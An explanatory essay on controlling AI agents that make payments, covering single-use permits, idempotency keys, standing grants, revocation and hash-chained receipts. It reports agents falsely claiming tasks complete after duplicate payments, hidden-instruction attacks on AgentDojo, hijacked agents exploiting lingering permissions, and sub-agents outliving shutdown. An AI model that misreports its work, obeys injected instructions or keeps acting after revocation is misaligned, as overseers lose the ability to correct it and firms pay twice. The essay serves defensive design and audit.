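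Checking an approval gets harder when one system stores it and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro addresses this with a *single-use permit*. Just before the action, the approval system issues a permit for that exact action, with a one-time number and a short time limit. The system that makes the change then checks the permit and uses it up in the same indivisible step, so a second attempt with the same permit fails. The whole exchange took about 50 milliseconds in tests.

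A permit works until it expires, even if the manager withdraws her approval in the meantime. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but gives actions less time to finish. When Santos-Grueiro set the limit at 100 milliseconds on cloud servers under load, about one action in 25 did not finish in time. At 300 milliseconds, nearly all did.

The permit must also rest on one complete approval. Suppose the manager approves a payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. A clerk then edits the record, creating version 8. The manager's deputy approves the same payment for version 8 but withdraws that approval an hour later. A gate might check separately whether any approval is still live and whether anyone approved the payment at the current version. The manager's approval would satisfy the first check and the deputy's would satisfy the second, so the gate would allow the payment even though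 no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to identify the approval it belongs to.

A bank won't usually accept a firm's permits, so the gate can't use up the permit and move the money in a single step. If it sends the order first and crashes before marking the approval as used, it may pay again after the restart. If it marks the approval first and then crashes, the order may never go out. A missing payment is easier to repair than a duplicate, so the gate should mark the approval as used, record the attempt and only then contact the bank.

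### When the bank does not answer

Suppose the gate sends the order at 14:07 and the connection drops, which leaves the payment in the state "outcome unknown". The bank's list of recent payments shows nothing for invoice 7731, but the order may still be in progress.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the delay has a known limit. A procedure that sends a second order when the first never arrived will also send one when the first is delayed long enough, because it cannot tell the two cases apart.

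In the paper's experiments, agents running on current models used simulated services, including billing and email, and the researchers made requests fail in various ways. When a reply was lost but an immediate lookup could show what had happened, the six strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they repeated one in 56% of runs. That rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, so using a better model reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported that the task was complete.

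Waiting helps if the firm knows how long to wait. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

Idempotency keys avoid the guesswork. When the researchers made every simulated service accept them, with no other change, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate while the first was still in progress. The remaining duplicates came mostly from agents that had sent the first request without a key, since adding one later could not protect that request.

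*RetryBench* states the rule for retries exactly. Sending the order again is justified in only two situations:

- There is proof that the first attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.
- The bank guarantees that the same order with the same key will not produce a second payment.

The guarantee applies only if the order's contents are unchanged and the bank still has the key, which it keeps for 24 hours in the benchmark's example. If an order times out on Friday afternoon, resending it on Monday could pay the supplier twice.

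The gate should keep the key. A model may choose the wrong one because of how the prompt labels it, and a payment shouldn't depend on that wording. In *RetryBench*, the prompt sometimes included a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 10 of 40 cases when the invalid one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other models in the same family made no mistakes.

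Software can create the key in several ways. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. The software has to save this key for later attempts, because recomputing it in another time slot would give a different key. *Guarded Commits* computes it from the digest of the approval record, which ties one approval to one payment.

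But the approval of invoice 7731 expires at 14:20. If the bank is unreachable until 15:00, a repeated order might be the first to arrive, and the payment would happen after the approval had expired. *Faramesh* requires a new evaluation in such cases, and the manager may have to approve again. Her new approval would have a different digest. A key computed from it would also differ, so the bank would treat the order as a new payment. While the first order's outcome is unknown, the gate should attach the new approval to the original attempt and keep the old key.

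If the bank does not accept keys, the gate should block any other payment of invoice 7731 and have a clerk ask the bank what happened, rather than resend the order automatically. The supplier may have to wait until the next day, but it will be paid only once.

### Compensation and sagas

If a payment goes through and turns out to be wrong, the firm can't erase it, but it can try to offset it with a second action, such as a refund. This is called *compensation*, and it dates back to *Sagas* (1987), a database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem.

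They were concerned with database transactions that run for a long time. A database normally locks the data a transaction uses, so a long one can keep everyone else waiting. Their solution was to split it into a series of short transactions, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, each of which takes effect immediately. They called the whole series a *saga*. Each step that might have to be undone has a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. Either all the steps complete, or the system stops after some step *j* and compensates for what it has done in reverse order:

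*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensation does not restore the earlier state exactly, since other people may have seen and used the intermediate results. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* similarly counts a second charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged.

For invoice 7731, the steps might be to reserve the invoice so that nobody else pays it, send the payment, enter it in the books and email the supplier. Releasing the reservation is easy, but compensating for the payment means asking the supplier to return the money, and a fraudster won't return it. The firm should therefore finish all its checks before sending the payment. If entering the payment in the books then fails, the software should keep trying rather than reclaim the payment, because the firm owes the money.

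A refund can time out like any other action, so it needs its own idempotency key as well as its own approval. If the firm has paid invoice 7731 twice, the refund request must include the bank's reference for the second payment, so that nobody reverses the legitimate one. The gate should not compensate for a payment while its outcome is still unknown, because the firm might then ask the supplier to return €12,400 that it never received.

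## Reusing, expiring and revoking stored approvals

The finance manager's approval of invoice 7731 could be used only once, and the gate marked it as used before contacting the bank. Firms also store approvals that they mean to use many times. These let the manager concentrate on the payments that need attention, and they let an agent keep working at night, when nobody is there to approve each €40 invoice.

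*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work that is unimportant and easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk for higher-stakes work. Payments are hard to reverse, so a standing permission to make them should only cover sums the firm can afford to lose.

### What a general rule leaves out

Suppose the manager approves a €300 invoice for printer toner in January and ticks "always allow". She knows the supplier and remembers the order. The software can store the supplier and the amount, but not her reasons, so in June the rule might let the agent pay €300 for toner that nobody ordered.

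A grant can also come to cover more payments without anyone editing it. The firm's standing grant covers invoices under €500 to accounts it has paid before. Once the gate pays invoice 7731, the grant also covers the account ending in 4471. If that account turns out to belong to a fraudster, he could then send invoices for €490 that nobody would review. It is safer to keep a separate list of accounts for the grant and have an employee decide which ones to add.

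*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals from ordinary tasks can stay usable in later tasks and sessions, letting an agent act without asking again.

### Scope and lifetime

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says a grant should name the resource, the permitted operation, limits on the values, an expiry, any approval still required, and whether the agent may pass the grant on. Most "always allow" buttons record much less.

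| Scope | Coding agent | Payments agent | What it may also let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Search files | Make payments | Searches of private folders, payments to any account |
| Command or type of request | Run the typesetting program `pdflatex` | Pay one supplier's invoices | Files outside the project, a new account for that supplier |
| Exact resource | Read one folder | Pay one supplier at the account ending in 0932 | Any amount, unless there is a separate limit |
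| Task | Fix one bug | Pay this month's stationery invoices | Whatever the software wrongly infers from the description |

*Options, Not Clicks* describes the permissions that two coding agents, Claude Code and Cursor, offered in May 2026. Both had fairly fine-grained permissions for their built-in functions, but for outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, they mostly offered "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for the whole tool. Claude Code let users limit an "Always Allow" rule to one project, but this only determined where the rule applied, so a file search that the user allowed while working in `/project/sales/` could still search `/home/`.

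A stored approval can last for a single use, a session, a project, or indefinitely. A session may last for months if the agent runs on a server. A time limit is easy to check but rarely matches how long the work takes. If a repair takes five minutes and the approval lasts an hour, a hijacked agent can use the approval for the remaining 55 minutes. The approval can instead expire after an event, such as the payment of the month's last stationery invoice, with a fixed end date in case the event never happens.

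An unattended agent stops when its grant expires, so the gate should prompt the manager to renew the grant while she is still in the office. The renewal screen should list the payments the agent made under the old grant, because otherwise she will probably renew it out of habit.

### How much a standing grant can cost

Suppose the manager lets the agent pay invoices of up to €500, at most 20 a day, for five days. The most it could pay is

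€500 × 20 × 5 = €50,000

That is about four times the amount of invoice 7731, which the firm wouldn't pay without a phone call. It is also twice the €25,000 that the manager may approve alone. The gate should therefore compare a grant's maximum total with the approver's limit, and this grant should need the director's approval as well.

Each limit lowers the figure, at some cost in extra requests. The table changes one limit at a time:

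| Change to the grant | Most the agent could pay | What the manager has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | €50,000 | Approve the grant once |
| €250 per payment | €25,000 | Review invoices between €250 and €500 |
| 8 payments a day | €20,000 | Review the ninth and later ones |
| Expires after one day | €10,000 | Renew it every day |
| €1,000 in any 24 hours | €5,000 | Review payments on unusually busy days |
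| €3,000 over the whole grant | €3,000 | Renew it early if the money runs out |

The firm's agent makes only eight payments a day, so a limit of 20 adds €30,000 of risk with no benefit. If its small invoices usually come to €700 a day, a limit of €1,000 in any 24 hours would cut the exposure by 90% and rarely interrupt anyone. The firm can also limit the grant to invoices that match an order. The agent could then pay no more than the total of those invoices, however high the other limits are.

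The count has to run over a rolling period here too. A five-day grant that starts on Thursday at 14:05 falls on six calendar dates, so a counter that resets at midnight would allow 120 payments, or €60,000.

Copying a grant can also multiply the exposure. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item. If two sub-agents each got a copy of the €500 grant with its own counter, they could spend €100,000, so the gate's count has to include every copy.

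### Reusing an earlier decision

*Guarded Commits* also tries to save reviews, but without asking the approver for a general rule. When an action needs approval, the software looks in the ledger for an earlier decision about the same situation. It reuses that decision only if three things hold:

- The version of the policy is the same.
- The two situations match exactly, once the software has put both into a fixed form.
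- The person who decided is still qualified. The software can check, for example, that nobody has withdrawn her authority since.

Each reuse creates a new record for the current action. The record points to the earlier decision and includes the result of the check on the reviewer. The gate then applies its usual four conditions, as if the reviewer had just made the decision. The chain of records must lead back to a person's decision or to a rule that the policy permits, and the software can't base one reuse on another.

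The researchers replayed public records of 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 translated passages for Wikipedia and 1,447 writing suggestions. They counted how many reviews reuse would have avoided, and how often the reused decision differed from the human reviewer's decision. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| | Reviews avoided | Disagreement, all cases | Disagreement, avoided reviews only |
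|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.9% | 0.04% | about 4% |
| Translation | 16.8% | 5.3% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | about 38% |

The last column matters most to a firm considering reusing decisions. The middle column looks better because it includes all the cases a person still reviewed, where there was nothing to disagree with. The 4% for code review is based on only about a dozen disagreements.

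I suspect much of the difference comes from what counted as "the same situation". For code, the comparison included the proposed change and the results of automatic checks. For translation, it included the original passage and the two languages, but not the draft translation that the reviewer was judging. For writing suggestions, it included the preceding text and the type of request, but not the suggestion, so two quite different suggestions could share one decision.

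The researchers also tried rules that skipped review without any earlier decision. For code, a rule that let through changes to documentation raised the share of avoided reviews to 8.5%, with about 0.1% disagreement overall. For translation, a rule let through short passages that passed checks of terminology and structure. It avoided another 8.21% of reviews but added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement, so the rule's approval differed from the human decision in about 63% of the extra skipped reviews. In a sample of disagreements that a keyword search could classify, reviewers had mostly smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the rule's checks did not cover. Many of these edits may have been matters of taste, and disagreement doesn't show that the reviewer was right. Still, a rule that reviewers would have overridden more often than not is a poor basis for skipping review.

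These figures leave out the third part of the test because the public records lacked proof of the reviewers' credentials. A firm that applied all three parts might reuse fewer decisions.

The payments agent would gain almost nothing from this method. Every invoice has its own number, so an exact match should never occur. If the firm left the number out of the comparison, the approval of one invoice could also release payment for a duplicate. For small payments, a standing grant with a total limit is the better choice.

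### Taking the permission from the task

Another way to avoid broad grants is to work out what a task requires and permit only that. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in OAuth, the standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without the password. A user who wants to send Bob $100 typically has to let the agent make transfers in general, including other amounts and to other recipients.

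Their system, PAuth, treats the task as the authorization. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and each service receives a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts from it the one transfer Chase should expect: a quarter of the Citi balance, to Citi.
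3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a signature, so the agent can't change the number.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and passes on the signed balance. Chase does the division itself and accepts.
5. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

PAuth is meant to leave no permission in place after the task. Its designers tested it on 100 tasks, most from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents. It caught all 634 calls that deviated from the task. As originally worded, 29 of the tasks led to a question for the user because they left out a detail or referred to a file. After the researchers filled in the details, none did. This moves part of the work to the start, since somebody has to write the complete task and check it before signing. That may still be worthwhile, because 44 of the tasks needed at least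 three calls, and the user would otherwise have had to check each one.

PAuth would not have helped much with invoice 7731. "Pay invoice 7731" implies a payment to the account on file, and the firm's own records would show that this account ends in 4471, so the transfer would match the task. Services also have to adopt PAuth or put a proxy in front of their systems, and each service can read the task.

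In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the list of permitted calls changes during the task. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent finds that its user is called "alice" on Slack, the list can shrink from "send Slack messages" to "send Slack messages to alice". A program that reasons about logical formulas checks whether each update would permit anything that the old list didn't. If it wouldn't, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

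On AgentDojo, hidden instructions succeeded in 39.9% of attempts without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, even though the test approved every wider list automatically. When a person reviewed the first list and each wider one, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but the number of prompts a user would see in a day can't be calculated from this figure because it is a share of updates rather than of actions or tasks. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

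### Narrower grants that end sooner

*Options, Not Clicks* keeps the "Always Allow" button but narrows what it covers. Its system, Conleash, describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data are and what the call does. When an agent wants to search a sales folder, the user can allow only that search, all searches in that folder, or something wider. Later calls inside the chosen boundary run without a prompt, and the first call outside it triggers a new one.

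The researchers replayed 50 sessions in which developers had used a coding assistant at work. Of 1,435 calls, 291 went beyond what the user had previously allowed, and Conleash caught 278 of them. Permissions for a whole tool caught none, which follows from their design. The researchers defined the boundaries themselves, and many of the calls that crossed them were presumably harmless. The user would still have had to answer a prompt for each one, or between five and six per session on average, not counting false alarms.

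In a study with 16 people, Conleash let 41.9% of calls run because an earlier decision covered them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting permission available covered the whole tool. They may have been more willing to click "Always Allow" because it allowed less than the whole-tool permission did. Conleash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so a firm would have to add expiry separately.

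*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the problem of expiry. In one example, a coding agent adds a timeout setting to a file and finds that it must also edit a second file. A contract written before the task lets it request access to that file, and the access ends when the tests pass. The file's name stays in the model's context, but further attempts to edit the file fail. The agent can't keep the access by claiming that it needs more time, because only events observed by the surrounding software can close or reopen it.

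Santos-Grueiro compared this system, PORTICO, with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. When the agent tried to use an old permission, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often real agents misuse old permissions.

The drawback was that PORTICO left more work unfinished. In one set of tests, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. In another set, on real code projects, it completed 31 of 42, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some permissions ended too early, and sometimes the agent did not ask for a new one. Nobody was available to answer prompts in these tests. If a person had rescued each of the 11 failed runs, about a quarter of the 42 runs would have needed at least one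 extra prompt.

### Revoking a grant

Suppose a clerk reports a strange invoice on Friday morning, and the manager revokes the €500 grant at 10:00. With the original limits, each day's delay could have cost the firm another €10,000. What she can still prevent depends on how far each payment has got:

| At 10:00 | Effect of revoking the grant |
|---|---|
| Three payments wait in the outbox | The gate cancels them |
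| The gate is sending one to the bank | It may go through, and the gate has to find out |
| The bank holds one for Monday | The firm has to ask the bank to cancel it |
| A sub-agent has a copy of the grant | The gate refuses its next request |
| The bank has made two payments | They stand, and a refund needs its own approval |
| A supplier has received an email | Nobody can take back what it told the supplier |

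The first row holds only if the gate's last check before it sends each payment covers revocation. Santos-Grueiro makes the same point about calls that PORTICO has already permitted.

An agent's work can continue after the agent has been stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who successfully cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and ends the agent's process. But a queue on another server has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there can still act on it. Revoking the token doesn't help if that program never checks the token again, or if the agent has already used it to obtain another token.

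Their solution gives each grant a number. Revocation raises the number, and every service that can carry out an action refuses requests with the old number. The services then report which actions they had already accepted and which messages are still in transit between them. The system declares the grant finished only when these reports match. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

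An agent may also work under two grants at once. If the purchasing department revokes its grant, the agent can continue a job that the marketing department has independently authorized, but the software must first record that the job now depends only on marketing's grant. Shutting the agent down would stop legitimate work, and leaving the record unchanged would let the agent continue under purchasing's revoked grant.

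In Zhu and Wang's tests, an already scheduled action still went ahead in all three runs that relied on cancelling the task or on raising the number alone. When the service also checked the number, it blocked the action in all four runs, including one after a restart. The tests used no real outside services. A bank won't check a firm's numbers, so for payments the last effective check is at the gate.

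This is another advantage of keeping the bank's key there. If sub-agents held their own keys, the firm would have to find and cancel every one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone stops the agent that launched them. It recommends that each delegation pass on less authority than the delegating agent has, and that software check every privileged action against current permissions. Because all payments go through one gate, a forgotten sub-agent can still waste computing time, but it can't spend the firm's money under a revoked grant.

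Other permissions, such as access to a shared folder, may lie outside the gate. To revoke these, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would have the control software mark every delegated copy as invalid and notify the running agents. The agents would then stop new work and report any sub-agents they can't reach. The log would record how long this took and what happened in the meantime. The firm would set a time limit for revocation beforehand, and a person would have to treat any overrun as an incident.

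More people should be able to revoke a grant than to create one. The clerk who noticed the strange invoice isn't allowed to approve payments, but there is little harm in letting him suspend the grant until the manager has looked at the invoice, because if he is wrong, a few small invoices are paid late.

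## Receipts and ledgers as evidence after the fact

Revoking the grant on Friday stops further payments, but the finance manager still has to find out which payments the agent already made and who or what allowed them. For invoice 7731, the gate stored her authorization record before it contacted the bank, so the record shows that she permitted the payment but not whether the bank made it. Schrock's approvals and Nelson's delegation receipts also come before the action, so they don't show whether it happened either.

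A receipt records what happened but does not authorize any action, so the gate must be built to reject receipts as permission. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of last month's receipt could try to have the same invoice paid again.

### A payment and a refusal

Errico's AARM specification requires a signed receipt for every action, including actions that the system refused or put on hold. Each receipt must contain:

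- **Action:** the tool, the operation, the input values and the time
- **Context:** the session, and what the system knew about it when it decided
- **Identity:** the person the agent acts for, the service account, the agent, and the permissions each had at the time
- **Decision:** the result, the rule that produced it and the reason
- **Approval:** who decided, what and when, if anyone had to
- **Deferral:** why the action had to wait and how the wait ended, if it did
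- **Outcome:** the result, or the error
- **Signature:** one that anybody can check offline with a public key

The receipt for invoice 7731 might look like this, again with made-up digests:

```
RECEIPT 2041

Action      create_payment: invoice 7731, EUR 12400.00,
            to account ...4471
            proposed Monday 9 March 2026, 09:12
Context     session 318, context digest d92a-07be
Identity    for the firm, task set by an accounts clerk
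            payments agent, release 14: may propose payments
            payment gate: may send payments
Decision    step up, under payment rules, version 12:
            new account needs approval and a phone check
Approval    approved by key FM-2, Thursday 12 March, 14:05
            authorization record 4096-7718
Deferral    none
Outcome     sent 14:06, confirmed by the bank 14:06,
            bank reference BK-55310
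Previous    19fe-c3d8   (digest of receipt 2040)
Signature   by the payment gate, over everything above
```

A minute later the manager turns down another payment. She had phoned that supplier too, and it had not changed banks.

```
RECEIPT 2042

Action      create_payment: invoice 7752, EUR 8150.00,
            to account ...6120
            proposed Wednesday 11 March 2026, 16:40
Context     session 325, context digest 83c5-f19d
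Identity    as in receipt 2041
Decision    step up, under payment rules, version 12:
            new account needs approval and a phone check
Approval    rejected by key FM-2, Thursday 12 March, 14:07
            reason: supplier says its account has not changed
Deferral    none
Outcome     nothing sent
Previous    5b7a-e201   (digest of receipt 2041)
Signature   by the payment gate, over everything above
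```

The refusal may be the more useful of the two, because the firm can learn from it that somebody is impersonating its suppliers and can use it to explain the delay if the real supplier complains about late payment.

The gate signs the receipts with its own key, so receipt 2041 shows only that the gate recorded an approval from the manager. Her signature is on the authorization record, and an auditor needs both documents. The manager should also get copies of both receipts. If somebody at the firm later pays invoice 7752 and deletes the record of her refusal, her copy may be the only evidence that she refused.

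Nobody should edit a receipt, even to correct it. When the bank doesn't respond, the gate writes a receipt with the outcome "unknown" and a second one once the outcome is known. AARM handles deferred actions the same way, with one receipt for the deferral and another for the final decision.

### Repeating the decision

A receipt may state that rule 12 allowed a payment when that rule did not allow it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system whose receipts let an outsider recompute the decision and compare the result with the one recorded.

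AgentBound checks every action against the permissions the agent has received, a "constitution" of rules signed by the agent's owner, and a contract that describes what the action does at the receiving service, such as whether anyone can reverse it. Each check returns "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest result applies. A person's approval can satisfy a review, but it can't override a denial.

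In the paper's example, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but version 3 of the constitution requires a review. The receipt records both judgments, the final result "review", and the human approval still needed.

The agent signs each receipt first, covering the action, the versions of the rules and the judgments. The enforcement service then signs all of that together with the agent's signature and the final decision. Changing any part afterwards invalidates at least the service's signature. The agent's signature is meant to stop the service from inventing a proposal that the agent never made. It adds little when one firm runs both the agent and the service, because that firm holds both keys. A hijacked agent might also decline to sign a receipt showing that its action was refused, in which case the service should store the receipt without the agent's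 signature.

To check a receipt, an auditor verifies the signatures, fetches the rule versions it identifies, and applies them to the recorded action. For invoice 7731, the auditor applies version 12 of the payment rules and confirms that a changed account needs a phone check. If the gate had skipped that rule, its result would differ from the auditor's.

The firm has to keep every old version of its rules for this to work. In AgentBound, an agent that runs on a schedule picks up the newest constitution before each run, so Monday's and Tuesday's receipts may refer to different versions. The decision must also come from fixed rules. If a second language model judged the action, running that model again might give a different answer even without tampering.

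Repeating a decision does not test the facts behind it. If the supplier record wrongly showed the account as old, the auditor's calculation would reproduce the gate's mistake. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys or can alter the ledger. AgentBound remains a design, and they describe tests for it but have not published any results.

### Linking each receipt to the one before

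AARM requires a signature on each receipt but doesn't require any link between receipts, so if somebody deletes one, the signatures on the rest are still valid. It recommends links only for the log of a session's context, and lists linked storage of receipts as a research direction.

A *hash chain* makes deletions visible. ("Hash" is another word for digest.) It works like this:

1. The gate writes and signs receipt 2041, then computes the digest of the whole receipt: 5b7a-e201.
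2. It puts that digest into receipt 2042 before signing it.
3. It puts the digest of receipt 2042 into receipt 2043, and so on.

Suppose somebody later changes the account in receipt 2041 to the old one. This changes the receipt's digest, but receipt 2042 still contains the original digest, 5b7a-e201. The forger could update receipt 2042 to match, but that changes its digest too, so receipt 2043 no longer matches. To hide one edit, the forger has to rewrite and re-sign every later receipt, which requires the gate's key. Deleting receipt 2042 also fails, because receipt 2043 still contains its digest.

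*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a chain of this kind with one receipt per line of text. In a worked example, a coding agent wants to publish a software package. The first receipt records that a rule requires approval, and the second records that a user called Alice gave it. Changing "alice" to "mallory" in the first receipt causes a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link on line 2. The checking software must report where each failure is. It may not skip a line it can't read, since that line could be the forgery.

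In Sahu's design, each digest covers the exact characters of the previous line, including its signature. The other drafts Sahu compares convert the previous receipt to a fixed written form before computing the digest, and different programs can produce different versions of that form. Using the exact characters avoids this problem, but a program that tidied up the file's spacing would break the link to every line it changed.

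A chain can have only one writer. If the firm ran two payment gates, both might link a new receipt to receipt 2042 at the same moment, so each gate would need its own chain.

### Proving one receipt among a million

Suppose a supplier disputes a payment in court and the firm wants to prove that the receipt was in its ledger. With a simple chain, the firm must also hand over every later receipt, up to a digest that the other side already trusts. This is slow and reveals the firm's payments to others.

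A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the proof. Here is one for four receipts:

```
              root
            /      \
          ab        cd
         /  \      /  \
        a    b    c    d
```

The letters *a* to *d* stand for the digests of receipts A to D. The software joins *a* and *b* and computes the digest of the pair, *ab*. It does the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*, and then with *ab* and *cd* to get the *root*, a single digest for all four receipts.

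To prove that receipt C is in the tree, the firm hands over receipt C and two digests, *d* and *ab*. The court's expert then:

1. computes *c* from the receipt
2. joins it with *d* to get *cd*
3. joins *ab* with *cd* to get the root
4. compares the result with the root that the firm published earlier.

If the two match, receipt C was in the ledger when the firm published the root. The expert has seen no other receipt.

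Doubling the number of receipts adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. A proof contains two digests when there are four receipts, three when there are eight, and 20 when there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. An agent that takes 400 actions a day would need about seven years to produce that many receipts. With the usual 32-byte digests, a 20-digest proof takes up 640 bytes.

The operator can use the same structure to prove that a log has only grown. Another short list of digests shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

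### What an intact ledger can still hide

Sahu warns against calling a chained log tamper-proof, because it only makes some kinds of tampering visible. The log also can't show that the gate recorded everything. A payment that bypasses the gate leaves no receipt and no gap in the chain, so only the bank's own list of payments can reveal it.

The chain also cannot show that the receipts are true. If a clerk enters a phone call that never took place, the ledger preserves the false entry unchanged. The timestamps come from the clock of the computer that runs the gate, and whoever controls that computer can change the clock.

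The end of a chain is also weak, because deleting the last 50 receipts leaves a shorter chain with no broken links. Sahu's format has a smaller problem with the last line. Software may add fields that the signature doesn't cover, and nothing else covers them until the next receipt arrives.

The biggest weakness is that one operator may hold both the log and the signing key. A dishonest administrator could then change a receipt, recompute every later digest and sign everything again, and the new chain would pass every check. A chain that only the firm keeps therefore gives an outsider little more assurance than the firm's word.

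An outside *witness* makes it much harder to alter the receipts undetected. Suppose that at 18:00 every day the gate sends the firm's auditor three things: the name of the chain, the number of receipts and the digest of the latest one. The auditor adds the date, signs the statement and keeps a copy. If somebody rewrites Thursday's receipts in June, the chain no longer leads to the digest that the auditor signed in March. If somebody cuts off the end, the number of receipts no longer matches the signed statement. The digest doesn't reveal the payments to the auditor.

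The witness also helps detect backdated approvals. If the ledger includes approvals, a thief who steals the manager's key in June can't backdate an approval to March unnoticed, because the auditor already has the digest from March.

However, an administrator can rewrite the day's receipts until 18:00. With 400 actions a day, a daily statement leaves up to 400 receipts open to rewriting, and an hourly one leaves far fewer. The witness must also refuse to sign two different versions of the same chain, or the firm could show one to its bank and another to a court. A witness also cannot tell whether a receipt was false from the start.

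Sahu leaves such statements for a later version of the draft, partly because some agents run on networks with no outside connection. That reason doesn't apply to a payments agent, which has a connection to a bank.

### Which log for which dispute

A *transparency log* is a ledger, usually built on a Merkle tree, that an outside organisation runs and others can check. Web browsers have used such logs for years to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

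| Log | What it costs | A dispute it can settle | A dispute it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database log | Almost nothing, since most software already has one | Two clerks disagree about who released a payment, and both trust the administrator | Somebody accuses the administrator of editing the log |
| Chained log | Some programming, and safe storage for the key | A clerk with access to the database, but not the key, may have edited a receipt | The bank suspects that the firm rewrote the whole chain |
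| Third-party transparency log | Fees or setup work, and dependence on another organisation | The firm and its bank disagree about whether a receipt existed in March | The firm may never have recorded the payment |

Receipts take up little storage. If each is a kilobyte, 400 a day add up to less than 150 megabytes a year. The main expense is managing keys and keeping the outside service available.

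For invoice 7731, a chained log with the auditor as a daily witness seems sufficient. It gives most of the benefit of a transparency log, and the auditor already works for the firm's owners. A company that runs payment agents for thousands of customers has more reason to use an independent log, because any customer might accuse it of changing the records.

### Eight drafts and no standard

A firm that wants a ready-made format has too many to choose from. Sahu's draft and the work Sahu compares it with include eight Internet-Drafts on records of agents' actions. All are individual proposals, and none is a standard.

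In most of the drafts, each record is signed and linked to the one before. Farley's draft (version 02, June 2026) makes the link optional. Marques's draft (version 07, July) adapts Farley's for regulated firms and requires the link. Drafts by Msebenzi (July) and Sharif (March) also describe chained records. Those by Toraman, Mih and Emirdag build on transparency services, and Emirdag's puts an independent custodian in charge of the log.

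Those three have the firmest base, because the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general architecture for transparency services as RFC 9943 in June 2026. But an architecture for outside logs doesn't specify which fields a receipt for an agent's payment should have. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a standard for AI system logs in final draft, and Sahu knows of no published work that maps agent receipts to it.

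Sahu's draft is the first version, dated 16 August 2026, and expires in February 2027. Sharif's and Emirdag's drafts, from March and April, would have reached their six-month limit by mid-October unless they were renewed. Sahu reports that commercial Mac software already uses the format and that four independent programs can check it, but all four seem to come from the same project, which weakens this evidence.

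An auditor may need to read today's receipts in ten years. Whichever format the firm chooses, it should record the format version in each receipt and keep a copy of the specification and the software that checks the receipts.

### Permanent records and deletable data

A ledger is meant to keep everything, but European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many situations. The receipts for invoice 7731 could contain a lot of personal data. The manager and the clerk are identifiable, the supplier might be a self-employed person with a private bank account, and the context might include emails from people unconnected to the payment. Deleting any of these receipts would break the chain.

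The right has exceptions. A supplier can't demand that the firm erase a payment record that bookkeeping law requires it to keep, or one that the firm needs for a legal claim. But these exceptions eventually expire, and they hardly justify keeping a stranger's email indefinitely.

The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The firm stores the email in an ordinary database and puts only its digest in the receipt. When the email is due for deletion, the firm can delete it without breaking the chain, because the digest remains. The receipt still shows that some evidence existed. Sahu recommends recording identifiers, counts and digests instead of messages or files, because receipts are shared with outsiders and last longer than ordinary logs.

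For short values such as account numbers, the software should add random data before computing the digest, as in Schrock's records. When it deletes the original, it has to delete the random data too. Until it does, the firm can still connect the digest to a person, so it should also treat the digest as personal data.

The receipts above identify the manager only as "key FM-2", and a separate directory links the key to her name. The firm can therefore remove her name some years after she leaves, although anyone who remembers that there was only one finance manager will still know who she was.

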